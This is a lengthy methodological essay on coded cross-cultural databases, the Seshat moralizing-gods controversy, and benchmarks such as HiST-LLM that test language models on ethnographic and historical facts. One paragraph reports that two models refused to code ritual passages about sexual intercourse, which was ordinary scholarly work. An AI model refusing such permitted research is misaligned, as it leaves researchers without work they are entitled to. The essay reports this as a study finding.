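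Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, checked the data and code. Of the 801 values for moralizing gods, 490 (61 per cent) had been "unknown" or "suspected unknown" in the databank. The code changed all of them to "absent", which the original article did not mention. Only one of the twelve regions, the middle Yellow River valley, had a recorded absence before the first appearance of moralizing gods. Across all 801 values, being missing correlated at 0.97 with being counted as absent, so there could be only about a dozen recorded absences.

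Changing blanks to "absent" can make a belief seem to begin later than it did. Suppose a people begins to believe in 1000 BCE that gods punish theft, grows steadily, and first writes about its religion in 300 BCE. The databank has blanks for those seven centuries, then "present". If the blanks become "absent", the belief seems to begin in 300 BCE, after most of the growth. Something similar happened with Hawaii. Reconstructions from Polynesian ethnography suggest that Hawaiians believed in supernatural punishment for moral wrongs well before European contact, but in the 2019 data the belief first appears when Europeans who could write about it arrived.

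Conquest also distorted the data. In six of the twelve regions, moralizing gods first appear in the data with conquerors or missionaries. Where an empire took over a region, the databank recorded the whole empire's population as the region's. The recorded populations of the Deccan, Sogdiana and the Kachi Plain therefore jump from a few thousand people to between 18 and 22 million within a century, just before the new gods arrive.

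When Beheim and colleagues removed the unknown values, the threshold at one million people disappeared. When each first appearance of moralizing gods was moved back by one century, the smallest step in the data, complexity grew faster after the gods appeared than before. In the six regions without conquest or missions, the two periods did not differ significantly, and the gods came first only with a shift of 300 years.

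Beheim and colleagues describe the original finding as "reversed", which is stronger than these tests allow. Moving the dates a century earlier shows how fragile the result was, but it is not evidence that anyone believed in moralizing gods then. Their statistical model estimates that moralizing gods emerged about 950 years before the first record, but it extrapolates from better-documented societies to those without data. We can safely conclude only that the 2019 data could not show whether moralizing gods or complex societies came first.

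The Seshat team at first defended the paper. *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods* pointed out that moralizing gods and complexity were still associated in one of the critics' reanalyses. This was true, but an association does not show which came first. The team retracted the article in July 2021, and a revised version appeared in June 2022, according to a notice on Keio University's *Big data reveals coevolution of religion and society over 10,000 years* (2019).

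The team accepted that its procedure had been wrong but stood by its conclusion. In their retraction note, quoted in *Big Gods and big science* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022), they said that they should have labelled many of the values "absent" or "inferred absent" from the start, rather than "unknown" and converting them later. On this view, historians often had grounds for thinking the belief was absent, but the databank had failed to record those grounds.

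Silence about a trait is better evidence that it was absent when the source covers the subject in detail. Suppose that half of all societies have moralizing gods, and that a detailed account of such a society's religion would mention them nine times in ten. If a detailed account does not mention them, the probability that they were absent is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or 91 per cent. If the account is so thin that it would mention them only one time in five, the probability is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4), or 56 per cent, barely above the initial 50 per cent. Beheim and colleagues note that earlier research had inferred absence only where a detailed account of the religion existed.

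The team then recoded the data, replacing the yes-or-no variable with several graded ones. It published 210 pages of narratives about religion in each region and 219 pages of tables with a reason for each code. Whitehouse, Francois and colleagues (2022) report in *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* that the corrected analysis confirms the original finding that the largest increases in complexity came before moralizing gods.

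The other new analysis by Turchin and colleagues tests what drove the change. It predicts each value from conditions in earlier centuries, so warfare, for example, counts as a driver of religion if it helps predict religion in a later century. Warfare and productive agriculture helped predict both complexity and moralizing religion, while moralizing religion did not drive complexity. Complexity and moralizing religion would then be correlated because they share causes.

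In *Coding, causality, and statistical craft*, Lightner, Bendixen and Purzycki (2022) argue that problems with the data, the analysis and the causal reasoning make it impossible to test the hypothesis in this way. One of their complaints is that Turchin and colleagues replaced most of the missing values with "inferred absent" without basing this on the historical record. Turchin and colleagues replied that the critics had evidently not read the published reasons. They also listed eight places, including Iceland and Hawaii, where they had coded some moralizing punishment for small societies with little or no writing. For the Mande of the Inland Niger Delta, they had left the value unknown.

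The coders did have reasons for these values, but the reasons vary in strength. For the Paris Basin between 3200 and 27 BCE, they inferred that morality was not the main concern of religion, because it was not the main concern of any known polytheistic religion in pre-Christian Europe. They also inferred that supernatural punishment fell on individual wrongdoers, because oath formulas across the Indo-European languages suggest an old belief that oath-breakers suffer for it. These are sensible guesses, but they apply what is known of other and mostly later peoples to three thousand years in one region, so dozens of such values are not all independent observations.

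In *Big Gods and Big Societies*, Turchin calls the outcome a "decisive rejection" of the theory. He argues that dated data can rule out a cause, since a cause cannot come after its effect. He also objects, with some justification, to a simulation by his critics in which missing data raised the measured value of a belief instead of deleting it. But the argument from dates requires knowing when the beliefs arose, and the databank mostly records the dates of the evidence. The recoding is an improvement because it lets readers inspect the assumptions, but it can't supply evidence that nobody wrote down, and the order of events remains uncertain for small early societies.

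Inferred values can inflate a language model's score. A model that answers "absent" for moralizing gods whenever a society is small and has no writing will often match an "inferred absent", because the coders reasoned from a similar generalisation. The match counts as knowledge of that society, even though neither the answer nor the code was based on information specific to it.

### Can a culture be coded at all?

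Some anthropologists think better sources and more careful coding would not solve the problem. Bahrami-Rad and colleagues trace this criticism to Franz Boas, who wrote about the limits of the comparative method in 1896, and to Edmund Leach, who in 1964 called such comparisons "grossly misleading". The interpretive anthropologists who followed Clifford Geertz from the 1970s developed it into a general position. Whitehouse, who rejects this position, says it rests partly on the claim that nobody can divide a culture into separate units for comparison.

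What an act is depends on what people think they are doing. One man kills to restore his family's honour, another to let his brother's ghost rest, and a third because a council has chosen him to carry out its sentence. A coder can enter "revenge is a duty" for all three societies, but the people in them may not recognise one another's acts as the same kind of thing. A moral norm consists largely of such understandings. If the code leaves them out, the table no longer compares the norms, and more data or more agreement between coders will not fix that.

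The word "moral" may not have an equivalent in every society. Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* criticises a comparison of moral judgement across societies for counting food taboos as moral without asking whether any notion of "moral" fits all the societies. Purzycki, Pisor and colleagues point out in *The Cognitive and Cultural Foundations of Moral Behavior* that the Tsimane' of Bolivia have no word for "moral". To ask them about the morally correct choice in a game, researchers had to use a word for appropriate behaviour, which might also cover etiquette.

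Whitehouse replies that interpretation on its own offers no principled way to choose between rival readings. He compares it to studying mirrors by listing everything they reflect, without asking how they reflect light. He also defends counting. After noticing similarities between Barth's account of Baktaman initiations and his own observations among another people of Papua New Guinea, he proposed that rare and painful rituals bind small groups. Scholars then applied the theory to many other cases, but he could not tell whether scholars with contrary evidence had not taken part. He and a colleague therefore coded about 100 variables for 645 rituals from 74 cultures. His argument for using codes alongside interpretation is good, but it does not show that any particular code is sound, and Whitehouse was the first author of the retracted article.

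The validation of the Atlas is better evidence against the sweeping version of the objection, because meaningless codes would not predict how long women abstain from sex after childbirth several generations later. The objection would also rule out ethnographers' own descriptions, since an ethnographer who writes in English that a people regard revenge as a duty has already translated their norm into foreign terms. If that sentence can be accurate, so can a code that repeats it.

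But the objection still largely holds for norms whose meaning is in dispute. Deciding whether a couple lives with the husband's parents is much easier than deciding whether two peoples mean the same thing by honour. Codes are most reliable when they record a concrete judgement about a described act, such as whether kinsmen who accept payment for a killing have behaved properly, and least reliable when they rate something as broad as "loyalty".

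### Asking people directly

One way to avoid imposing categories on people is to let them supply their own. Purzycki and colleagues mention a researcher who took a ready-made morality questionnaire to Montenegro, got answers that missed the point, and had to switch to open-ended questions. In their own study, they asked more than 600 people at eight sites to list up to five behaviours that make someone a good person and up to five that make someone a bad one. The sites included Hadza camps in Tanzania, two communities on the island of Tanna in Vanuatu, a Fijian island, and the city of Kyzyl in Siberia.

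They scored each answer by how early it came in a person's list. If someone lists n behaviours, the one in position k scores:

(n + 1 − k) / n

The first of five therefore scores 1, the third 0.6 and the last 0.2. Adding up the scores for one behaviour and dividing by the number of people interviewed, including those who never mentioned it, gives its overall salience. These were the leading answers for a good person, from 643 people:

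| Behaviour | People who listed it | Salience |
|---|---|---|
| Generous, shares | 178 | 0.18 |
| Helpful | 183 | 0.17 |
| Honest | 129 | 0.14 |
| Respectful | 144 | 0.13 |
| Loving | 113 | 0.11 |
| Kind | 88 | 0.10 |

Many people also said in effect that a good person is good, which had a salience of 0.22.

The answers overlap only partly with the seven kinds of cooperation that Curry and colleagues looked for. Generosity and helpfulness fit under reciprocity, but Purzycki and colleagues could not clearly match honesty, love or kindness to any of the seven. Bravery did not reach the cut-off of 0.10, although Curry and colleagues found it praised in 32 of their 60 societies. Earlier ethnographers may have paid more attention to warriors than these respondents did, or bravery may matter less where there is little fighting.

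The lists also show disagreement, which a coded record cannot do. Generosity had the highest salience of any specific behaviour, but only 28 per cent of respondents listed it. The others may still have thought it important, since they could name only five behaviours and a list shows what comes to mind first. Purzycki and colleagues treat a norm as more or less common within a group, so a society has a distribution of views instead of a single value.

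In the second part of the study, participants played a game for money designed to test whether they would break the rules to favour some people over others. Those who had listed honesty or dishonesty were slightly more likely to follow the rules. Religious beliefs predicted honest play better. It remained unclear whether it mattered how common these values and beliefs were in the community.

Such interviews don't rely on a single observer or date from long ago. The codes still reflect one person's categories, because Purzycki compiled and coded the English translations of all the lists. However, the original answers are public, so anyone can recode them. The small number of sites and the breadth of the question are larger limits. Eight communities are too few to measure coverage, and six of them follow a world religion, about which a model's training data will include a great deal of text.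 A list of virtues also doesn't show what those virtues require, such as whether a helpful and respectful man should avenge his brother.

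## Quizzing models on coded databases of societies

The free lists cover eight communities, whereas the coded records have values for hundreds of societies. The simplest way to use those values is to turn each one into a question, ask a model without giving it any text to consult, and compare its answers with the recorded values. No published study appears to have done this for moral norms, although the Ethnographic Atlas, the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, D-PLACE and eHRAF all contain suitable material. So does the Database of Religious History, which holds more than 250,000 data points from experts on religion.

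The closest study used the Seshat databank, which covers past states and other polities. Hauser and colleagues turned about 36,000 of its data points into a quiz, the History Seshat Test for LLMs (HiST-LLM), and gave it to seven models in August 2024.

### From a coded value to a question

Each question names a characteristic, a polity and a range of dates, and the model must choose among "present", "inferred present", "inferred absent" and "absent". "Inferred" means that the coders had little or no direct evidence and reasoned from indirect evidence. The quiz covers 383 variables, including shields, public markets and the deification of dead kings.

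Hauser and colleagues told each model to act as a history expert and showed it four solved questions on the same broad subject. The model then had to summarise the evidence, reason briefly and give the letter of one answer, even if it was unsure.

One of the solved questions is about the "supernatural enforcement of purity" between 1775 and 1886 in Chuuk, the Micronesian islands where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft. The coded answer is "inferred present". The supporting note cites early twentieth-century accounts of spirits that made people ill for breaking rules, such as the rule to abstain from sex and fish before visiting the spirits' reefs. The coders presumably assumed that the belief was older than the accounts.

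Only an exact match counts as correct. On a question like this one, a model would get no credit for answering either "present", which is nearly right, or "absent", which is quite wrong.

The boundary between direct and inferred answers is also hard to predict. The coders marked fasting in the rituals of Tokugawa Japan as "inferred absent" because their sources did not mention it as part of the ritual. They marked the risk of death in the rituals of the Akkadian Empire as "absent" because a detailed source did not mention it. More information about Japan or Akkad would not help a model predict which label the coders chose.

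The prompts also mistakenly list the answers in two different orders. The general instructions use present, absent, inferred present, inferred absent, while the questions use present, inferred present, inferred absent, absent. A model that followed the general instructions would give the letter B for "absent", which the scoring program would record as "inferred present". The solved examples use the same order as the questions, so most models probably followed that one, but the inconsistency may have lowered their scores.

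### The scores

Balanced accuracy was the main measure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM*, an online record of how each model did on each of the 36,577 questions, also reports plain accuracy. The last row of the table shows the score a program would get by answering "present" every time.

| Model | Balanced accuracy, four answers | Balanced accuracy, two answers | Plain accuracy, four answers |
|---|---|---|---|
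| GPT-4 Turbo | 46.0% | 60.0% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4o | 44.7% | 63.2% | 50.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40.8% | 62.6% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 39.5% | 62.6% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39.0% | 60.2% | 48.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.6% | 57.9% | 44.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.6% | 57.6% | 38.9% |
| Always "present" | 25% | 50% | 47% |

(One sentence in the published article gives the range for four answers as 37.3 to 43.8 per cent, which conflicts with its own table and abstract.)

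All seven models beat random guessing on balanced accuracy, but not by much. Hauser and colleagues also rescale the scores so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. For GPT-4 Turbo this gives:

(0.46 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.28

The best model's plain accuracy was 53 per cent, which looks better than 46, but a program that always answered "present" would have scored 47 per cent, because that is the share of answers coded "present". GPT-3.5 Turbo and the smallest Llama scored lower than that program would have.

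The two-answer column uses only "present" and "absent". Hauser and colleagues included it to find out whether the models lacked historical knowledge or just failed to separate direct evidence from inference. No model did much better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so separating evidence from inference was probably not the main difficulty. Hauser and colleagues do not explain whether they merged the inferred values with the others or left them out.

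Hauser and colleagues conclude that the models fall short of expert knowledge. No historian took the quiz, though, so a perfect score represents agreement with the databank, not a level that any expert has reached. A specialist on Rome might do badly on questions about Borneo, and might disagree with other specialists on Rome about what to infer. Hauser and colleagues suggest comparing the models with people in future work.

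The published margins of error, about half a percentage point either way, are also too small because they were calculated as if the questions were independent. Galton's problem applies here too. Upper Egypt alone accounts for 3,390 questions, many of them about successive dynasties that shared most of their institutions.

### Periods and places

The models did better on early periods than on recent ones. Their average balanced accuracy was 45.1 per cent for 8000 to 6000 BCE and 35.7 per cent for 1500 to 2000 CE. GPT-4 Turbo scored 55.3 per cent on the earlier period and 38.7 per cent on the later one. Hauser and colleagues suggest that the models handle the limited knowledge we have of early societies well but do poorly with the complexity of later ones.

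A simpler explanation is that the early questions are easier to guess. One published example concerns written fiction in a polity of 7800 to 7200 BCE. The coders entered "absent" and cited the date of the first cities, which appeared more than three thousand years later. A model can reason the same way without knowing anything about the polity, since nobody had writing in 7500 BCE. Balanced accuracy removes the advantage of always giving the same answer, but not the advantage of a good rule such as "no writing before 4000 BCE, and no gunpowder before 800 CE".

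Hauser and colleagues compared the models only with random guessing. A small program given the variable and the date, but not the name of the polity, would be a more demanding baseline. If GPT-4 Turbo could not beat that program, its score of 46 per cent would not be evidence that it had learned anything about particular societies.

The differences between regions were smaller. These are averages over the seven models:

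| Region | Questions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Latin America | 2,178 | 42.1% |
| Central and southern Asia | 8,140 | 40.7% |
| North America | 1,915 | 40.4% |
| North Africa and western Asia | 8,525 | 39.5% |
| East and south-east Asia | 8,432 | 39.4% |
| Europe | 4,828 | 38.9% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 1,547 | 36.5% |
| Oceania | 1,012 | 35.5% |

Hauser and colleagues interpret the low scores for Oceania and sub-Saharan Africa as a possible sign of bias in the training data. In Complexity Science Hub's *Can ChatGPT Pass a PhD-Level History Test?*, Peter Turchin, one of the team, adds that the models are much weaker on societies outside North America and western Europe. The scores don't support his claim about western Europe. The models scored 41.6 per cent on the Paris Basin, lower than on seven areas elsewhere, including the Basin of Mexico, the Kachi Plain in Pakistan and the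 Galilee.

The regional labels are also broader than the data they cover. "Sub-Saharan Africa" consists of two areas, and 84 per cent of its questions come from the inland delta of the Niger. The "North America" data come mostly from Cahokia, the site of a large town on the Mississippi.

The scores for single areas are more informative for ethnography. The ten lowest-scoring of the 35 areas include the Kapuas basin in Borneo (29.5 per cent), Chuuk (31.1), the hills of southern China (31.7), the lowland Andes (32.0) and Oro in Papua New Guinea (34.8). Ethnographers have described the peoples of such places more fully than historians have. GPT-4 Turbo scored 25.2 per cent on questions about the coast of Ghana, no better than guessing, and 54.1 per cent on questions about Susiana, in south-western Iran.

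Each of those ten areas has fewer than 300 questions, so the figures are rough. Their questions also probably come mainly from recent centuries, for which scores were generally low, whereas Susiana has a long prehistory in which many of the things asked about did not yet exist. The models may have learned less about the kinds of peoples common in the ethnographic record, or the questions about those peoples may be harder to guess. Comparing areas within the same period and on the same variables would help separate these two explanations.

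### Norms, religion and weapons

Few of the questions concern morals. Hauser and colleagues report scores for ten broad subjects:

| Subject | Questions | Average of seven models | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social complexity | 8,167 | 43.4% | 48.7% |
| Well-being | 1,845 | 41.7% | 46.7% |
| Warfare | 9,157 | 41.2% | 45.5% |
| Institutions | 2,078 | 41.0% | 47.6% |
| Cults and rituals | 3,144 | 38.7% | 45.8% |
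| Legal system | 1,736 | 37.6% | 50.1% |
| Social mobility | 851 | 36.7% | 38.6% |
| Religion and normative ideology | 8,334 | 36.0% | 42.8% |
| Economy | 469 | 36.0% | 39.4% |
| Discrimination | 796 | 36.0% | 42.0% |

Moral questions fall mainly under "religion and normative ideology", which is tied for the lowest average. That heading also covers matters such as whether rulers became gods after death, and the moral questions within it have no separate score. The published examples under "legal system" deal with leases, the seizure of property by the state and the coexistence of several legal systems rather than with punishment, which has no separate score either.

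Complexity Science Hub reports that the models did best on legal systems and social complexity. Legal systems was one of GPT-4 Turbo's best categories, but the average score of all seven models in that category was among the lower ones.

The gap of about five points between warfare and religion is weak evidence that models have learned less about norms than about weapons. Weapons follow technology, so the date alone often indicates whether a polity had them. Questions about ideology also depend more on the coders' interpretation. For example, the coders entered "inferred absent" for an ideology that encouraged people to provide public goods in the Roman Empire between 285 and 394. They noted that emperors and the ruling class still provided these goods, but that the ideal had weakened among other elites. A well-informed historian could easily have answered "present".

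Anyone could now calculate a moral score without asking a model any new questions. The public dataset, *HiST-LLM* (2025), lists the variable, category and region of every question, and the Stanford record contains each model's results. One category covers precepts about morality and supernatural beings, and includes the Chuuk question.

Such a score would still measure belief more than moral judgement. A people may think that spirits punish adultery, or may condemn adultery without involving spirits, and the code distinguishes only the first case from the rest. Some database codes for morality also do not fit the four answers. For example, Seshat's online databank covers moralizing supernatural punishment in Kwararafa, a former state in what is now Nigeria, from 596 to 1599 with the single inferred value "A~P", which is neither "absent" nor "present".

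### Since 2024

These scores come from models that developers replaced long ago. The team planned to test newer ones, such as OpenAI's o3, but no later results on this quiz seem to have appeared, and the Stanford record still lists only the original seven models. *Reasoning4Sciences*, a June 2026 review, found that nobody had systematically evaluated reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on historical tasks.

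Newer models do very well on ordinary history. *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026) tested models on the history paper of the Polish school-leaving exam. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2, while human candidates averaged 44.1. Nearly all the models did better on world history than on Polish history, but the gap was negligible for the top two and reached 10.8 percentage points among the others.

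Good exam results don't imply that these models would also do well on HiST-LLM. GPT-4 Turbo scored 46 per cent on the Seshat questions, although it had already scored 95.8 per cent on a standard test of high-school world history. School exams cover material that many textbooks repeat, while a databank also includes material that perhaps three specialists have written about. Current models would very probably beat 46 per cent, given how much they have improved at almost everything else, but exam results don't indicate by how much.

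Members of the Seshat team have meanwhile used language models to collect data. *Unravelling Hallucinations* (Holder, 2026) describes a project that gathered information on assassinations, civil wars and rural uprisings in 571 polities. People then had to check the output for accuracy. Norms are usually harder to verify than events like these.

### When the answers are in the training text

Contamination could inflate any of these scores. Hauser and colleagues think it matters less for HiST-LLM than for most tests, because HiST-LLM is meant to measure which facts a model has retained. Their reasoning holds if the model learned the facts from histories. But a model that had memorised the databank's own tables could reproduce a code without being able to answer the same question in other words. The low scores suggest that models had not memorised the tables on a large scale.

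*Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Scalable Historical Data Annotation* (2024) partly tests whether models rely on memorised tables. Its researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o to generate tables of population, economy, government and similar variables for Turkey, Japan and Ecuador. They compared the output with Seshat data, public since 2017, and with Chronos, a then-unpublished dataset. Memorisation should have produced a closer match with Seshat, but in five of six comparisons the output matched Chronos better. Average correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.90 for Chronos and from 0.51 to 0.87 for Seshat.

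However, Chronos, which has no moral variables, uses simpler scales, and this may explain the difference. High correlations are also easy to achieve on scales that tend to rise over time. The economic scale in Chronos runs from subsistence through coinage to stock markets, so if a model predicted a steady climb for every region, its predictions would correlate well with the record even if it had little information about any of them.

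Contamination is a much greater problem for a quiz made from web pages. In *No Culture Left Behind*, Fung, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built a dataset called CultureAtlas that mentions 2,557 ethnolinguistic groups, about twice the number of societies in the Ethnographic Atlas. They began with Wikipedia pages on topics such as holidays, dining etiquette and marriage in each country, and followed links up to two steps away. They also translated pages from each culture's main language into English. They then used a language model to pick out 127,000 general statements about customs from the 907,000 sentences collected. They kept 21,000 of these that were relevant to breaking a norm, and set aside 10,000 statements as a test.

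To create false statements for the quiz, Fung and colleagues showed a language model a true statement and asked it for untrue norms on the same topic. They then used GPT-4 to remove the obviously absurd ones and a web search to remove any that had support. For example, one true statement is that people in Bhutan may wear patterned silk dresses at festivals. Its false counterpart is that they wear "Khyenkhor Robes", woven with threads that monks have blessed.

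Models had to label each statement true or false. ChatGPT reached an F1 score of 93.1 per cent. It scored 93.6 for countries that supply a lot of text, such as France and Japan, and 92.1 for those that supply little, such as Laos and Bhutan. The best open model, Vicuna 13B, reached 73.7. If half the statements were true, a program that always answered "true" would have an F1 of 67 per cent (precision 0.5, recall 1), and most of the open models scored no higher than that or only slightly higher.

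ChatGPT's score looks like near-complete knowledge of the world's customs, and its gap between rich and poor countries almost disappears. There are several reasons to doubt this:

- Developers routinely train language models on Wikipedia, so ChatGPT had probably read many of the true statements or their sources.
- A language model wrote the false statements. A model might recognise them by their style, or because the words "Khyenkhor Robes" appear nowhere else.
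- Five people checked the quality of small samples, and their backgrounds were in places such as the United States, China, Korea and India. They could hardly vouch for statements about 2,500 groups.

The choice of questions would remain a problem even if every statement were correct and new to the model. The quiz covers only customs that someone has described on Wikipedia, which are the ones a model is most likely to have learned. Suppose Wikipedia describes the revenge norms of 20 peoples out of 100, and a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 18 of those 20 but can only guess for the other 80. It would score 90 per cent on a quiz built from Wikipedia. If the quiz were built from a coded record of all 100 peoples, the model would get about 40 more right by guessing, and its score would be about 58 per cent.

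Coded records are also subject to this effect, because their compilers preferred well-described societies too. But they cover the same questions for every society, so a researcher can see where the model's knowledge stops. CultureAtlas has one statement about envelopes in southern China and another about robes in Bhutan, so a researcher can't compare the two on a single norm or calculate a pattern accuracy. Many of its statements also concern food, clothing or grammar instead of right and wrong.

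### What the quizzes can stand in for

Kinship would be a natural subject for a test on ethnographic data, because the Atlas codes rules of marriage and descent for most of its societies. The recent kinship tests cover reasoning and vocabulary rather than whom the members of a society may marry or what they owe their kin. *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap* (2026) uses invented families with idealised relations to study reasoning. *Recognized but Not Produced* (2026) tests whether models use the right words for relatives in languages that make finer distinctions than English does, such as Hindi, Tamil and Korean, which have several terms for "uncle".

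The second study does raise a problem for multiple-choice quizzes, since a model that can select the right kinship term may still fail to use it when writing. The study therefore tests both abilities, with four-option questions and with messages, such as birthday greetings, that the model has to write. If the same is true of norms, a model could pick "revenge is a duty" from a list and still describe the same people as peaceful when a user asks an open question. Quiz scores would then overstate how accurate the model's answers to users are.

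HiST-LLM is a reasonable substitute for one part of the missing test. It shows that models with excellent marks in school history could do poorly on questions about specific past societies from the Seshat databank, and there is no obvious reason why norms would have been easier for them. But it does not test models well across the ethnographic record, because Seshat's polities are mostly agrarian, its questions are mostly about whether something existed, and the published scores do not show whether the models could tell one society from its neighbours. CultureAtlas tests only whether models recognise customs that are already well publicised. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* gave models the ethnographic passages to read, so its scores do not measure recall.

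The largest gap is in testing for bias, since nobody has checked whether the models wrongly credited small societies with moralizing gods or wrongly denied that they had them. Balanced accuracy can't show this, because it falls in the same way whether a model answers "absent" for a belief that was present or "present" for one that was absent. The only bias that Hauser and colleagues report is in the labels, where GPT-4o chose the two "inferred" answers much more often than the coders did.

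## Giving models ethnographic text to read or act on

A model that answers a question wrongly from memory may never have seen the relevant book. That explanation mostly disappears if the prompt contains the ethnographer's own description. If the passage says that a people settled killings with a payment, and the model still answers that they demanded a killing in revenge, then it has misread the passage or what it learned in training has overridden the text. Background knowledge still matters, because ethnographers leave a good deal unexplained, but missing knowledge alone can't account for this error.

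Some researchers ask models to code passages as anthropologists' assistants do, usually for practical reasons. In *A step-by-step method for cultural annotation by LLMs*, Dubourg, Thouzeau and Baumard (2024) proposed that GPT could annotate descriptions of non-industrial societies far faster than people can. Other researchers give a model a description of a people and ask it to act as one of them. No experiment of either kind seems to cover a broad set of moral norms, since the existing ones deal with rituals, fasting, folktales and bargaining games.

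### Seven models and 567 rituals

The most detailed coding experiment is *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation*, by Leonardo Goodall, Dor Shilton and colleagues. They tested models on 567 descriptions of rituals in 73 cultures from eHRAF. Half of the descriptions were longer than 653 words, and the longest had almost 9,000. For each ritual, the models had to code 121 features, such as whether it was a funeral, whether people danced and how aroused the participants were. Four of the features concern taboos, but few of the others relate closely to moral norms.

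The correct answers for 115 of the features came from a database that researchers had already used to test Whitehouse's theory of ritual. The other six were new and recorded whether people sang, chanted, prayed, marched, danced or otherwise moved in unison.

Each prompt gave the name and definition of a feature and the possible answers. Goodall and colleagues also tried asking about a whole category of features at once, which usually raised the scores a little. With the open models, they repeated this second method ten times and kept the commonest answer. The table shows each model's best result on each set of features, with precision and recall for the larger set:

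| Model | F1, 115 features | Precision | Recall | F1, six features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 (4B) | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.33 |

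The lowest score on the larger set was 0.12, for Llama when it answered one feature at a time.

The article also reports 0.47 for "the best LLM configuration", which is higher than any score in its tables for those features. The same figure appears in the supplement as the "mean best-model F1", so it is probably the average after choosing the best model separately for each feature. A researcher with uncoded texts could not know which model was best for each feature, so 0.41 is the right figure to quote. Both figures are from the January 2026 version, which seems to be the latest.

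These scores are better than they would be without any reading. Only about 16 per cent of the answers in the database are "present", so a program that always answered "absent" would be right about 84 per cent of the time but would have an F1 close to zero. DeepSeek (84 per cent) and GPT-OSS (82 per cent) were no more accurate than that program.

Perplexity Sonar, the only model that could search the web, was not given the passages. Its prompt contained the name of the ritual, the culture, and the author, date and title of the ethnography, and it had to find the rest online. Sonar's 0.23 is therefore better understood as a rough estimate of how well a model can do with web search but without the text. Goodall and colleagues remark that web access brought no advantage, but they compared a model without the text to models that had it. Sonar also did significantly better on European rituals than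 on those of most other regions, as one would expect if the web describes European customs more fully, though there were only 23 European texts.

### Where people and models disagree

Two people independently coded the six unison features, and their average kappa was 0.57. Goodall and colleagues compare this with the models' F1 scores, but the two measures are on different scales. Their supplement also reports the coders' "positive agreement", which is equivalent to F1 and so allows a more direct comparison:

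| In unison, people were | Kappa, two coders | F1, two coders | F1, best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singing | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Dancing | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Praying | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Chanting | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Marching | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Moving in some other way | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The last column overstates how well any single model did, because it uses the best model for each feature. The best single set-up averaged 0.55. The scoring also differs slightly, since each model is compared with the answers the coders agreed on after discussion, while the coders are compared with each other. Even so, the gap between people and models is much smaller than the headline score of 0.41 suggests. The models did clearly worse than people on singing and praying, and about as well on the features people found hardest.

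The human coders tended to miss features that were present, while the models tended to add features that were absent. On average, the coders missed a feature in 51 per cent of the cases where it was present, but wrongly reported it in only 4 per cent of the cases where it was absent. In the larger set, about two in three of the best models' "present" answers did not match the database. Longer passages made this worse, perhaps because they contain more phrases that resemble a feature without describing it. For the six unison features, however, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek missed more than they added.

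A single expert coded all but two of the 115 features in the larger set, and because people tend to miss things, its answer key may be unreliable. Suppose a feature is present in 30 of 100 rituals and the expert notices it in 15. A model that reads perfectly will report all 30, and the scoring will count 15 of them as mistakes. Its precision is 0.5, its recall is 1, and its F1 is 0.67. Nobody knows how many features the expert missed, and the rate of 51 per cent comes from six other features, some of them very hard to judge. But a perfect reader would probably have scored well below 1, and some of what the models "added" was probably in the text.

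A faulty answer key cannot explain all of the models' errors. The best models scored above 0.6 on a ritual's purpose and on movements such as dancing, which ethnographers usually state outright, but below 0.3 on psychological discomfort and levels of arousal, which a reader has to infer. They also did much worse when they had to choose among several grades instead of between "present" and "absent". Some moral norms are stated outright, as in "They despise a man who accepts payment for his brother", but many others are only implicit in a story.

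Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Perplexity Sonar also refused to answer questions about sexual intercourse. Their developers had presumably trained them to avoid the subject, so these failures don't reflect missing knowledge or poor reading. A test of moral norms would prompt such refusals more often than a test of rituals, because sexual conduct is one of the areas where societies differ most.

Goodall and colleagues doubt that combining several models would cancel out their errors, since the average kappa between pairs of models was only 0.23. That average includes Sonar, which had no text, and Llama, which in one set-up reported nearly every feature as present. Among the other five models the average is 0.42, which is less discouraging but still below the 0.57 for people.

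The article describes all seven models as state of the art, which is generous. Llama and Qwen were small enough to run on a laptop, and GPT-5 Nano was the smallest version of GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the closest to its developer's best model at the time. Developers have since released much stronger models, but no one seems to have published a rerun. Newer models would very probably read the texts better, but one expert's omissions would still limit their scores on the 115 features, so a rerun would need a second coder as well as a new model.

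### Fasting

GPT-4, an older model, did much better on a similar task. In *Generating units of cultural analysis with large language models*, Syme, Motos and Placek (2026) had it code passages about ritual fasting in 56 societies, also from the Human Relations Area Files. The variables included whether people gave up sex or other resources along with food. GPT-4 matched or exceeded human coders on the well-defined variables and flagged features that the coders had systematically overlooked.

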